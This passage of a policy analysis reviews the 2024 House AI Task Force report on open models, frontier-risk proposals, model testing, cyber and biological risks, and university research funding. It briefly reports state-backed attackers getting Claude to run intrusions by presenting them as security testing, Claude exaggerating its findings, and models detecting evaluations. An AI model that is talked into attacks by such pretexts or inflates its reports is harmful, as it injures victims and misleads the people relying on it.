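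In *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that favours open models and AI start-ups, called the chapter's findings on open-source AI "excellent" for people trying to build something new.

### Policy and the gap since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, but his administration went further than NTIA in supporting open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government actively encourage them, partly so that businesses and researchers in other countries would build on American models. In its last days, the Biden administration had introduced an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

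On the day that Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's closed model o1, first previewed about four months earlier. That gap was shorter than most earlier estimates. Organisations that answered NTIA in 2024 had mostly said that open models took between six months and a year and a half to match closed ones, although Meta and others thought that no general estimate was possible. Toner's centre at Georgetown had suggested asking the developers directly, but added that they might not want to answer.

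The release also supported one of NTIA's arguments against restrictions, that an American ban would achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing their weights.

Publishing an open model that is nearly as good as the best closed one carries less marginal risk, because it adds less to what criminals can already do, provided that they can get round the closed model's safeguards. But a small gap also shortens the warning that officials receive. NTIA had wanted them to use closed models as an early sign of what open models would soon be able to do, and a gap of four months gives Congress almost no time to respond. One strong open release does not prove that the gap has closed, and the best closed models were still ahead in 2026.

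The government has done some of the testing that the members and NTIA asked for. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with open and closed American models, and found that DeepSeek's were much easier to manipulate into answering malicious requests. This is close to what Kapoor and his colleagues had in mind, since it compares an open model with the alternatives.

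According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models. The framework uses R1 to show why a single test on the day of release is not enough. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get round the safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Testing before release has also become harder because the most advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework recommends the heaviest scrutiny, including outside audits, for any open model that is more capable than the best closed ones.

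## Risks from frontier models

Some researchers thought that the most capable AI models could become dangerous even if their developers kept the weights secret. They wanted companies to satisfy the government before training or releasing such a model. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist, made this case to the Senate in 2023 and later met the task force. Helen Toner and Tim Fist argued that, as a smaller first step, companies should have to tell the government what they were building.

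The members recommended neither. They agreed with Toner and Fist that nobody yet knew how to test a frontier model properly but, unlike them, did not treat this as a reason to start collecting information.

### The roundtables with chief executives

Appendix II lists seven people under "Roundtables with AI CEOs & Experts", and only Max Tegmark had a university post. The others were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, Thomas Siebel of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies.

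The heading is plural, so the seven may never have met as a group. None of them seems to have published an account of what happened.

The six business figures outnumbered the one professor, but they did not agree with each other. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman had called for an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, which is close to what Tegmark wanted. Gomez told the Guardian later that year that talk of doomsday distracted people from nearer problems such as misinformation. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had rejected the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, and he also opposed licensing.

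Andreessen's essay compared the campaign for AI regulation with Prohibition, which had the support of both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who profited from the ban. In the essay, safety campaigners were the Baptists, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped licences would keep out competitors. Tegmark would fit the first role well, and Altman the second. A member who had read the essay might have trusted Tegmark's argument less after hearing Altman make it, because OpenAI could afford the licensing paperwork and a start-up might not.

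### What Tegmark asked for

Tegmark (2023) explained his position most fully in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted to a closed Senate session in October 2023. He was one of 23 experts there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, and said lawmakers were acting too slowly on existential risks.

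The "pause letter" was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model available. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it encouraged work on making existing systems safer and more accurate. Tegmark complained to the senators that many headlines had missed this.

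His argument for restraint depended on distinguishing AI that people can control from "superintelligence", which he defined as systems so far beyond human ability that people could not understand or control them. He thought controllable systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined, so society would lose little by refusing to build superintelligence, which the leading companies had made their goal.

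Tegmark recommended five measures:

- Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable.
- Developers of advanced systems would have to meet federal cybersecurity standards. Anyone buying or renting large amounts of computing hardware, or carrying out a large training run, would have to register.
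- A central federal authority would regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies.
- Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm they caused. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI output.
- The government would spend more on research into AI safety and on ways of measuring risk.

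The list does not include a pause, but the licensing proposal was stricter than a pause in one respect, because it had no time limit. Tegmark wanted regulators to refuse all licences for uncontrollable AI until they could be certain that sufficient safeguards existed. He also wanted them to be able to restrict the publication of model weights as a condition of a licence, which conflicts directly with what the members later decided about open models.

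Tegmark offered people worried about innovation the example of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. Engineers at the company that made the faulty mechanism had already found the problem, but the company had not told its customers. The United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Tegmark argued that better regulation would have saved the industry from the public's reaction.

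Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it looks, because licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not prevent the accident, and power companies were already cancelling reactors over rising costs. It does show that a single accident can hurt an industry for decades, which gives companies a selfish reason to want good rules.

The Future of Life Institute raised other AI risks with Congress as well as catastrophe. Aguirre (2023), in the institute's statement on a Senate hearing that July, named discrimination and disinformation alongside existential risk. The institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), published while the task force was at work, gave senators proposals on testing advanced general-purpose AI, liability, the security of computing hardware, deepfakes and watermarking. Members who met Tegmark could have agreed with him on deepfakes even if they thought his view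 of superintelligence was far-fetched.

### Toner and Fist's first step

The task force members cited *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a short October 2023 article by Toner and Fist, in Appendix VI of their report. The article describes what Toner and Fist learned from workshops that Toner's centre at Georgetown and Fist's think tank had held that summer. The participants included supporters and critics of regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice.

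Fist had already co-written a much longer paper on the subject, *Frontier AI Regulation*, with Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). They argued that companies were unlikely to regulate themselves well enough. They wanted safety standards and ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, such as disclosure rules and whistleblower protection. Their examples of dangerous abilities included designing new biochemical weapons and evading human control.

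*Regulating the AI Frontier* is more cautious and deals mostly with practical difficulties, such as how to define "frontier." The term could mean the most advanced models at a given time, a category that moves as the technology improves. It could also mean every model above a fixed level of danger, which would eventually include many old ones. Toner and Fist preferred the moving definition because they saw the rules as a way to deal with uncertainty about what new models could do.

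A regulator also needs a way to identify these models. One option is to use the amount of computing power used in training, which officials can measure and which correlates strongly with a model's ability. A high threshold would automatically exempt small companies. But developers might find ways to do more with less computing power, or to understate how much they used. Toner and Fist compared this to the American rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large sums into smaller ones. They suggested combining computing power with other measures, such as test scores or the number of people using a model.

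They thought several of the stronger proposals were premature, including licences to train models, detailed rules on testing for dangerous abilities, and requirements to add particular safeguards before release. Nobody had established good practice for managing the risks of these models, and few people in federal agencies understood them. Heavy rules might also encourage companies to build systems just outside the law's scope.

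What the government could do immediately was require a register. A company would need to register a frontier model before it could legally sell it, and would report to the regulator in confidence on:

- how much computing power the training took
- the training data and design of the model
- its test results, including tests for dangerous abilities
- what the company was doing to manage risk and protect the weights from theft

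Officials would learn about the technology by running the register, and would be better able to write stricter rules later if needed. Toner and Fist suggested the same gradual approach to testing. Companies would first report whichever tests they already did, and regulators would then require the best of them.

Toner had personal reasons for caring about visibility. She was on OpenAI's board when she wrote the article, and left after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned days later. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If a company's own directors could be that badly informed, Congress had little reason to think it would find out in time.

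### The requests and the report

| Request | Who made it | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in training the most powerful models | Future of Life Institute | Did not recommend one |
| Licences for the most capable models | Tegmark | Left regulation to existing agencies, with no general licence |
| Compulsory testing before release | Tegmark immediately; Toner and Fist once methods had improved | Supported better testing methods but did not require developers to use them |
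| A register of large models or training runs | Tegmark; Toner and Fist | Did not recommend one |
| A central regulator for general-purpose AI | Tegmark | Preferred the sectoral approach |
| Liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Tegmark | Discussed liability in healthcare |
| More public money for safety research | Tegmark | Supported federal AI research in general |

Tegmark and the members were closer on sectoral regulation than they appear in the table. He told the senators that existing rules, perhaps with minor changes, would often be enough for narrow AI in finance, healthcare or education. But he objected that a general-purpose model crosses the boundaries between agencies, so each may assume another is responsible. If a model helps someone plan a nerve agent attack, it is hard to say which existing regulator should have checked it.

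Tegmark and the members also disagreed about the burden of proof. Tegmark wanted developers to show that a model was safe, while the members wanted evidence of harm before the government restricted anything. Both sides praised the Food and Drug Administration, Obernolte for its work on AI in medical devices and Tegmark for making companies prove that medicines are safe before selling them. But the FDA also approves AI devices before sale, so Obernolte's example is itself a licensing system. His objection was to a *universal* licence. That distinction is reasonable because the FDA can test whether a scanner does its intended job, whereas nobody can list every use of a frontier model.

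The register would have been the easiest request to grant, because it would not have stopped any company from training or releasing a model and a version of it already existed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Congress could have written this into law. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, five weeks after the task force published its report.

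Bipartisan support for stronger rules was possible in 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes a plan by two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. The plan covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and applied only to models more advanced than any that then existed. The four senators thus accepted the argument that Congress should prepare for dangers before anyone could demonstrate them.

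In August 2024, eight California House Democrats, including task force members Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety measures for the largest AI models. They argued that the science of testing was not ready and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers. Among academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

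Obernolte has since moved some way towards the researchers by introducing the FRONTIER Act.

### "Theoretical safety concerns"

In their cover letter, the co-chairs of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) wrote that "breathtaking technological advancements" had made AI a focus of policy. They gave less weight to the dangers. The chapter on research and standards discusses "theoretical safety concerns" and cites *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) in a footnote.

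"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes four sources of catastrophe: people who use AI maliciously, competition that pushes companies and countries to cut corners, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control. All three wrote it at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

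"Theoretical" describes this list loosely. In 2024, criminals were already misusing AI, although not on a catastrophic scale, and companies were visibly racing each other. An AI system escaping control was still a prediction. A scientist may consider a theoretical result strong, but most people reading a congressional report will take the word to mean that the problem may never arise.

The footnote shows that whoever drafted the passage knew of the paper. It is weak evidence of university influence, because the three authors worked for a non-profit. It is even weaker evidence that the paper persuaded anyone, because the citation supports a statement that such concerns exist, and the members recommended none of the stronger measures that people with those concerns usually want.

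*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses within three days of the report's publication. Some of the experts listed in the report's Appendix II were pleased. Neil Chilson, for example, praised the task force's members for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks.

### Why testing was weak

The members recognised that methods for evaluating AI models were immature, and researchers on both sides of the dispute over catastrophic risk would have agreed.

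Testers usually begin evaluating a model for a dangerous ability by giving it a set of tasks, such as answering questions about growing viruses or breaking into a computer. They often compare its results with those of people. A low score is inconclusive, because a better prompt, an extra software tool or further training might have raised it substantially. If the model does well, testers still have to work out whether its answers about a virus would help someone in a real laboratory.

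Like Toner and Fist, the members did not ask Congress to require specific tests. They supported developing standards, traditionally the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works with companies and researchers on voluntary technical standards.

Testing improves when testers have access to the newest models, but companies decide whether to give it. A government that waits for mature tests before requiring access may therefore wait a long time. Toner and Fist's plan would avoid this delay by requiring companies to report their own tests from the beginning, while the government built up enough expertise to check them.

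### What became of the AI Safety Institute

The government already had a body for this work, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST in November 2023 with a budget of about $10 million for the following year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published tests of an Anthropic model that November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, a day after the House report came out.

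Companies took part voluntarily, and no law required the institute to exist. In September 2024 Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a centre in NIST by law to do similar work under a name without the word "safety". The House science committee approved the bill, but it did not become law.

The Trump administration made a similar change without Congress. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented this as a move away from regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, continued to work on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and became responsible for examining foreign models. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave it a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

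The work that the members valued therefore survived, and in some respects grew. But Tegmark's main request, a general federal requirement that developers submit models for testing, had still not been met. When the White House issued an executive order on AI in mid-2026, the president of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". A few days later, the institute responded to a warning from Anthropic about AI that improves itself, in which the company considered a pause.

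### Weapons of mass destruction

The members used the national security chapter mostly to discuss the armed forces' own use of AI, rather than the threat of AI-assisted weapons. They made recommendations on congressional oversight, training for Defense Department staff and cooperation with other countries. They also asked Congress to keep overseeing policy on autonomous weapons, an issue on which Tegmark's institute has campaigned for years.

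The task force's recommendation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in its report's chapter on open and closed models, focuses much more on the physical tools needed to make such weapons than on the information a model might supply.

There are good arguments for controlling materials and equipment, which are easier to control than information. Scientific papers already contain a great deal of dangerous information, and Congress cannot recall them or published model weights. If DNA synthesis companies screen their customers and orders, they can stop a would-be attacker whichever model the attacker used.

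The weakness of the approach is that an experiment can fail for reasons other than missing equipment or facts. Laboratory work depends on practical skill, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy and knowing what to change. Beginners normally learn this from someone experienced, and the worry is that frontier models could provide that guidance instead.

Researchers tested this directly in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material.

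| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did slightly worse on the main measure, which supports the members' view that information is not the main obstacle.

The percentages on the first line represent four people in one group and five in the other. Almost everyone failed, so the trial could not detect a modest advantage. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. The participants were also beginners using the models of mid-2025, so Congress cannot learn from this trial what a trained biologist could do with a newer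 model.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has found a larger effect on planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus if they had a language model as well as the internet. The two results are compatible because writing a plan takes much less practical skill than carrying it out. Together they give some support to the emphasis on physical tools, at least for beginners, but they also suggest that models had begun to remove one of the obstacles the members left out of their recommendation.

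### Cyberattacks

The task force members described advanced cyberattacks by AI as "largely speculative". This was defensible in December 2024, although open to dispute. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported that state-backed hackers were using language models for routine work such as translation and fixing code. The companies had found no significant new kind of attack.

University research had already produced evidence to the contrary. In April 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an AI agent, a system that can use software tools and take a series of steps by itself, on 15 real, publicly known security flaws. The agent, built on GPT-4, exploited 87% of the flaws when the researchers gave it the published description of each one, but only 7% without the description. This suggests that GPT-4 could often exploit a known flaw but could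 rarely find one itself, so the paper could also be used to support the members' sentence.

The sentence was out of date within a year. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to carry out the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data, and that people intervened at only a few important points. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

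Anthropic is the main source for this account and published few of the technical details outsiders would need to check it. Some security specialists doubted the estimate of how much the AI had done. The company also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings, so the attackers still had to check its work.

Independent tests make the general picture more credible. According to the UK institute's report, the best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth about two years earlier. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would have been harder to attack.

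This does not mean the members should have predicted a particular attack. But a register like the one Toner and Fist proposed would have required companies to send the government their cyber test results, so Congress could have followed the improvement through 2025 without relying on what companies chose to publish. The members recommended monitoring the risks of open models without such a source of information. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic was able to close the attackers' accounts and warn the victims, which no developer could have done if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

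## Federal funding for university research

Federal agencies pay for much university research, but for its chapter on research, development and standards, the task force held no expert session on funding. The closest session was on technical standards, where members heard from two federal officials and no academics.

The task force members accepted most of what universities had been telling Congress for years. They agreed that public money had built American AI, that universities could no longer afford the computers they needed, and that companies would not pay for every kind of research the country needed. But they did not say how much Congress should spend.

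### How universities reached the members

The proposal in the chapter that universities shaped most is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. It grew out of a 2020 proposal by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for a "national research cloud", which more than 20 other universities supported. Anna Eshoo introduced a bill that year to create a planning group, and Congress adopted the idea at the start of 2021. The group's 12 members included Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, other academics, officials and company researchers. In January 2023 the group published a detailed plan with a budget.

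Six months later Eshoo, Don Beyer, Jay Obernolte and the Texas Republican Michael McCaul introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. All but McCaul later sat on the task force, and Obernolte chaired it, so its chair already supported NAIRR before the expert sessions in 2024. Universities greatly influenced this part of the report, but mostly before the task force existed.

The House science committee was another route for academic input. It shared several members with the task force and had just held a hearing on AI research when the task force began. At the launch, the Computing Research Association (CRA) promised to work with the task force and stress the importance of research. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, was pleased with the result.

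The members' figure for private investment appears in the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from the Stanford institute that had proposed the research cloud. They also cited a history of AI by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Mitchell was not among the university researchers who met the task force.

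An organisation that campaigns for public computing money also published some of the best-known evidence that universities needed it. That does not make the evidence wrong, and the Index takes its investment figures from a commercial data company. But members who rely on universities for advice about university funding are likely to get favourable answers, and nobody at the recorded sessions had the job of arguing against the funding.

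In 2021 AI Now and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, warned that NAIRR could strengthen the largest technology companies, because the government would probably have to rent much of the computing power from them and a generation of researchers would learn to work on their systems. The groups also doubted that giving more people the means to build large models would make those models more accountable to the public.

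### Why the government should pay

According to AAU's *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research*, the task force's members attributed American leadership in AI "largely" to decades of steady federal investment. They wrote that the government pays for research that companies have little incentive to fund, including work that matters for national security, public health and weather forecasting. They added that university research leads to thousands of new companies and trains the next generation of scientists.

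The long-standing economic argument for federal funding is that a company that pays for a basic discovery cannot keep all the benefits, because competitors read the paper and hire the people who wrote it. Companies therefore tend to spend less on basic research than would be best for society. Government can fund the research that companies don't, and it can wait decades for a result. Neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, were unfashionable for long periods, and few investors would have paid for research on them throughout.

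The United States played a smaller part in this history than the members suggested. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of their most important work on neural networks at Canadian universities with Canadian public money. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, in 2017. The Canadian example supports public funding in general, and the Google example shows that companies do sometimes publish basic advances. It is harder to say what would have happened if the United States had spent less.

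The members compared $2.9 billion of federal spending on AI research in 2023 with $47.4 billion of private investment in 2022, about 16 times as much. When they wrote, the Stanford institute had already published a private investment figure for 2023, $67.2 billion, which is about 23 times the federal spending that year.

Neither ratio compares spending on research alone, because private investment here means money that investors put into AI companies, which also spend it on salespeople and offices. It also leaves out what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own laboratories. The cost of training a model is a better measure of how far universities have fallen behind. The 2024 AI Index estimated that OpenAI used $78 million of computing power to train GPT-4. It also counted 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities working alone.

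### Why researchers leave

New AI PhDs, like research money, have shifted toward industry. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry and about 42% stayed in universities. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. The AI Index took these figures from a survey of university departments run by the CRA, the lobby group for academic computing, which also supplied evidence on other questions.

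The members treated the loss of researchers as a problem because companies and universities study different things. A company has good reasons to make its own model faster or cheaper, but fewer reasons to publish evidence that the model discriminates or to work on a method that would help its competitors. Universities also train the people companies hire, and a department that loses professors cannot train as many.

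More computing power would help universities keep only some of their AI researchers. Professors who leave because they cannot run their experiments might stay if NAIRR gave them the chips, but those who leave because a company offers five times the salary probably would not. Not every departure is a loss to science, since people who move to industry often keep publishing and some of them come back. The task force members also recommended better AI education and training, which should increase the supply of researchers but would not change where they choose to work.

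### Many small projects or a few large ones

Federal agencies normally spread research money widely. A typical grant pays for a professor and a few students, and officials accept that many projects will fail. This works well when nobody knows which idea will succeed, but less well when a single experiment needs thousands of chips. The task force members recognised that agencies have to choose between supporting many small projects and a few large ones.

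The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, had already set up 27 AI institutes with partners for about $500 million, an average of $18.5 million each. An institute's funding usually lasts five years, so each received less than $4 million a year on average, which is a large sum for a computer science department but far too little to train a frontier model.

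The NAIRR pilot, which the NSF launched in January 2024, had $30 million that year. If the NSF had spent all of it on renting AI chips, at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, it would have bought 12 million chip-hours.

| Number of projects | Chip-hours per project | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 600,000 | 68 |
| 1 | 12 million | 1,370 |

A project with three or four chips can study an existing open-weight model, retrain a small one, or test a new method on a modest scale. A project with 68 chips can train a fairly small model from scratch, but it could not reproduce the largest model Meta released in July 2024, which took about 31 million chip-hours to train.

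The 400 small projects would depend on companies such as Meta continuing to publish weights. If the companies stopped, the same money would buy much less. The members covered open models and research funding in separate chapters, but their decision not to restrict open weights probably helped academic researchers more in the short term than any of their funding recommendations.

Companies also donated computing power to the pilot. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, promised $30 million of computing and software, matching the government's figure for 2024. The donation made the pilot much more useful, but it also lent some support to the warning from AI Now and Data & Society, because researchers came to depend partly on a company whose products they might want to criticise.

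### What the members recommended

CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) welcomed the members' support for fundamental research at American universities but noted that they had given no amount or target. The chapter's other recommendations were that Congress monitor the effects of AI on industry and the country, help universities turn research into products, encourage partnerships between government and companies, develop computing infrastructure and data for researchers, and stay involved in international standards.

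The Senate's bipartisan roadmap of May 2024 had been much more specific. It called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence, starting in the 2026 financial year. It also called for the Senate Appropriations Committee to fund parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that had authorised large increases in research spending, which Congress had never fully funded.

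| | What academics and advisers had asked for | Senate roadmap | House report |
|---|---|---|---|
| General funding | At least $11.9 billion for the NSF in 2025, from a coalition that includes universities | At least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence | Continued support for research, with no amount |
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years, from the 2023 planning group | Pass the CREATE AI Act and fund the programme | "Examine" the question, in the research chapter |
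| AI testing | More public money for safety research, from Max Tegmark | Fund the AI Safety Institute and related work | Support for better testing methods, with no amount |

The planning group's budget for NAIRR comes to about $430 million a year, so the 2024 pilot had roughly 7% of what the group thought the full programme needed. Task force members who had read the plan could have adopted that figure, reduced it or explained why it was too high.

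The senators' $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that finished its work in 2021. Technology executives were prominent among its members, so the figure was not simply the universities' request. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Horvitz was a member.

The roadmap also had little effect. It did not bind the appropriators, and Congress appropriated far less than $32 billion. The House members may have thought an unaffordable target would only damage their credibility. They also needed the agreement of Republicans who wanted to cut domestic spending. All 24 members could more easily accept a report that praised research and left the amount to others, but universities could not later use such a report to hold anyone to a funding commitment.

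In the research chapter, the task force asks Congress only to examine codifying NAIRR, which means establishing it in law. Beyer and Obernolte have described the task force's position more firmly. In a statement carried by Augusta Free Press on the day of the report's release, Beyer said that the report recommended codifying the programme. At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte said that the task force had "called for codifying" it.

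Both men sponsored the CREATE AI Act, so it would be natural for them to read the recommendation in the strongest way. The members may also have agreed to more in private than they put in this chapter. Beyer told Nextgov in 2025 that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific legislative proposals, and he mentioned the CREATE AI Act when describing the bills he hoped would pass.

### Money for safety research

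The chapter contains no separate fund for AI safety research. A university laboratory studying why a model deceives its users would have to compete for general research money with laboratories trying to make models more powerful.

Academics already had a few sources of money for this work. In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a private foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, announced a jointly funded $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. NAIRR's first call for projects also included safe and trustworthy AI. These sums were small compared with what companies were spending to make their models more capable.

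Universities could also do safety research with general funds. Much of it requires a model's weights and moderate computing power, which academics can get if the model is open and NAIRR provides the chips. One objection is that general funding follows what professors and reviewers already find interesting, so a government that considers a subject neglected normally has to set money aside for it.

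The House Science Committee has since moved a little in that direction. In June 2026 it approved a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to the committee, members accepted an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who had served on the task force, to include research on explainability and interpretability, meaning how a model reaches its answers. They also accepted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

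Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and to let it hire enough technical experts to do its job, but withdrew both. However, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that his wider AI bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times the early budget of the AI Safety Institute that it replaced. Most of the money would pay for government testing, and university researchers would benefit only if the centre gave them contracts or shared its methods.

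### The National Science Foundation's budget

Congress controls science spending in two stages. It first passes a law that authorises a programme and often names a maximum sum. It then decides each year, in a separate appropriations law, how much the programme will actually receive. The NSF's recent budgets show how far apart the two can be:

| | Amount for the whole NSF |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act for 2024 | $15.6 billion |
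| Provided by Congress for 2024 | $9.1 billion |
| Requested by the White House for 2026 | $3.9 billion |
| Provided by Congress for 2026 | about $8.8 billion |

The Trump administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the agency by more than half. The administration promised to protect AI and quantum research, but AI also depends on mathematics, statistics and other fields that the request would have cut. In January 2026 Congress passed a law that rejected nearly all of the reduction. Members of both parties voted for the law, which did more for university research than the task force had, although there is no sign that the task force's report influenced them.

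The NSF cancelled well over a thousand grants in spring 2025, including many on misinformation and on diversity in science. It also tried to limit *indirect costs*, the part of a grant that pays for buildings, electricity and administration, to 15% of the direct costs. These are real research expenses for a university that runs its own computer centre. The AAU and other groups sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the limit that June.

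In 2024 the universities' associations were asking for billions of dollars more, and a year later they were in court to keep the funding they had. AI did better than most subjects. In July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million for AI institutes, with contributions from companies, and the administration's AI Action Plan supported continuing NAIRR. At a January 2026 hearing, Obernolte listed researchers' access to computing power among the subjects on which the plan and the task force agreed. The witness was Michael Kratsios, by then the president's science adviser.

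### The CREATE AI Act

The House science committee approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), three months before the task force finished. The full House never voted on the bill. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to none.

The pilot was due to last two years but was still running in June 2026, when MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* described it as a shared resource that provided data, cloud computing, software, educational tools and places to test AI systems. But a pilot depends on the agency's annual budget and on the goodwill of the companies that contribute, so a professor planning a five-year project cannot be sure that it will exist in the third year. The bill would reduce this uncertainty by giving the programme a legal basis, although appropriators would still have to fund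 it each year.

The bill also has support outside universities. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, among the bill's supporters. These companies have reason to support it, since a public programme that buys computing power creates customers for the companies that sell it, and most of the students who learn to use the equipment will eventually look for jobs in industry.

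The committee was less willing to expand other programmes. At the same session it approved a bill on AI education at the NSF by 33 votes to none, after rejecting two Democratic amendments. One would have written into law an NSF programme that helps more colleges build up AI research, and the other would have allowed up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. The committee's summary does not give reasons for the rejections. They fit the pattern of the task force's report, in which members of both parties supported research in general but not specific spending on it.

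According to Roll Call (2026), the draft framework by Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined a legal basis for NAIRR with rules for frontier models and federal preemption of many state AI laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, so the two split the draft into separate bills. The science committee could then approve the uncontroversial parts by itself.

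That solved the committee problem, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and said the bills might be recombined into one in December. That would give NAIRR a better chance of a vote, because leaders rarely find time for a small research bill. It would also tie NAIRR, the least controversial proposal in the package, to preemption, which has the most opposition. Sam Liccardo, the Democrat who now represents Eshoo's old district, said he had yet to see "a serious AI bill" come to the floor.

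The November elections then gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass Obernolte's legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was by then rewriting the frontier-safety part and might go ahead without Obernolte.

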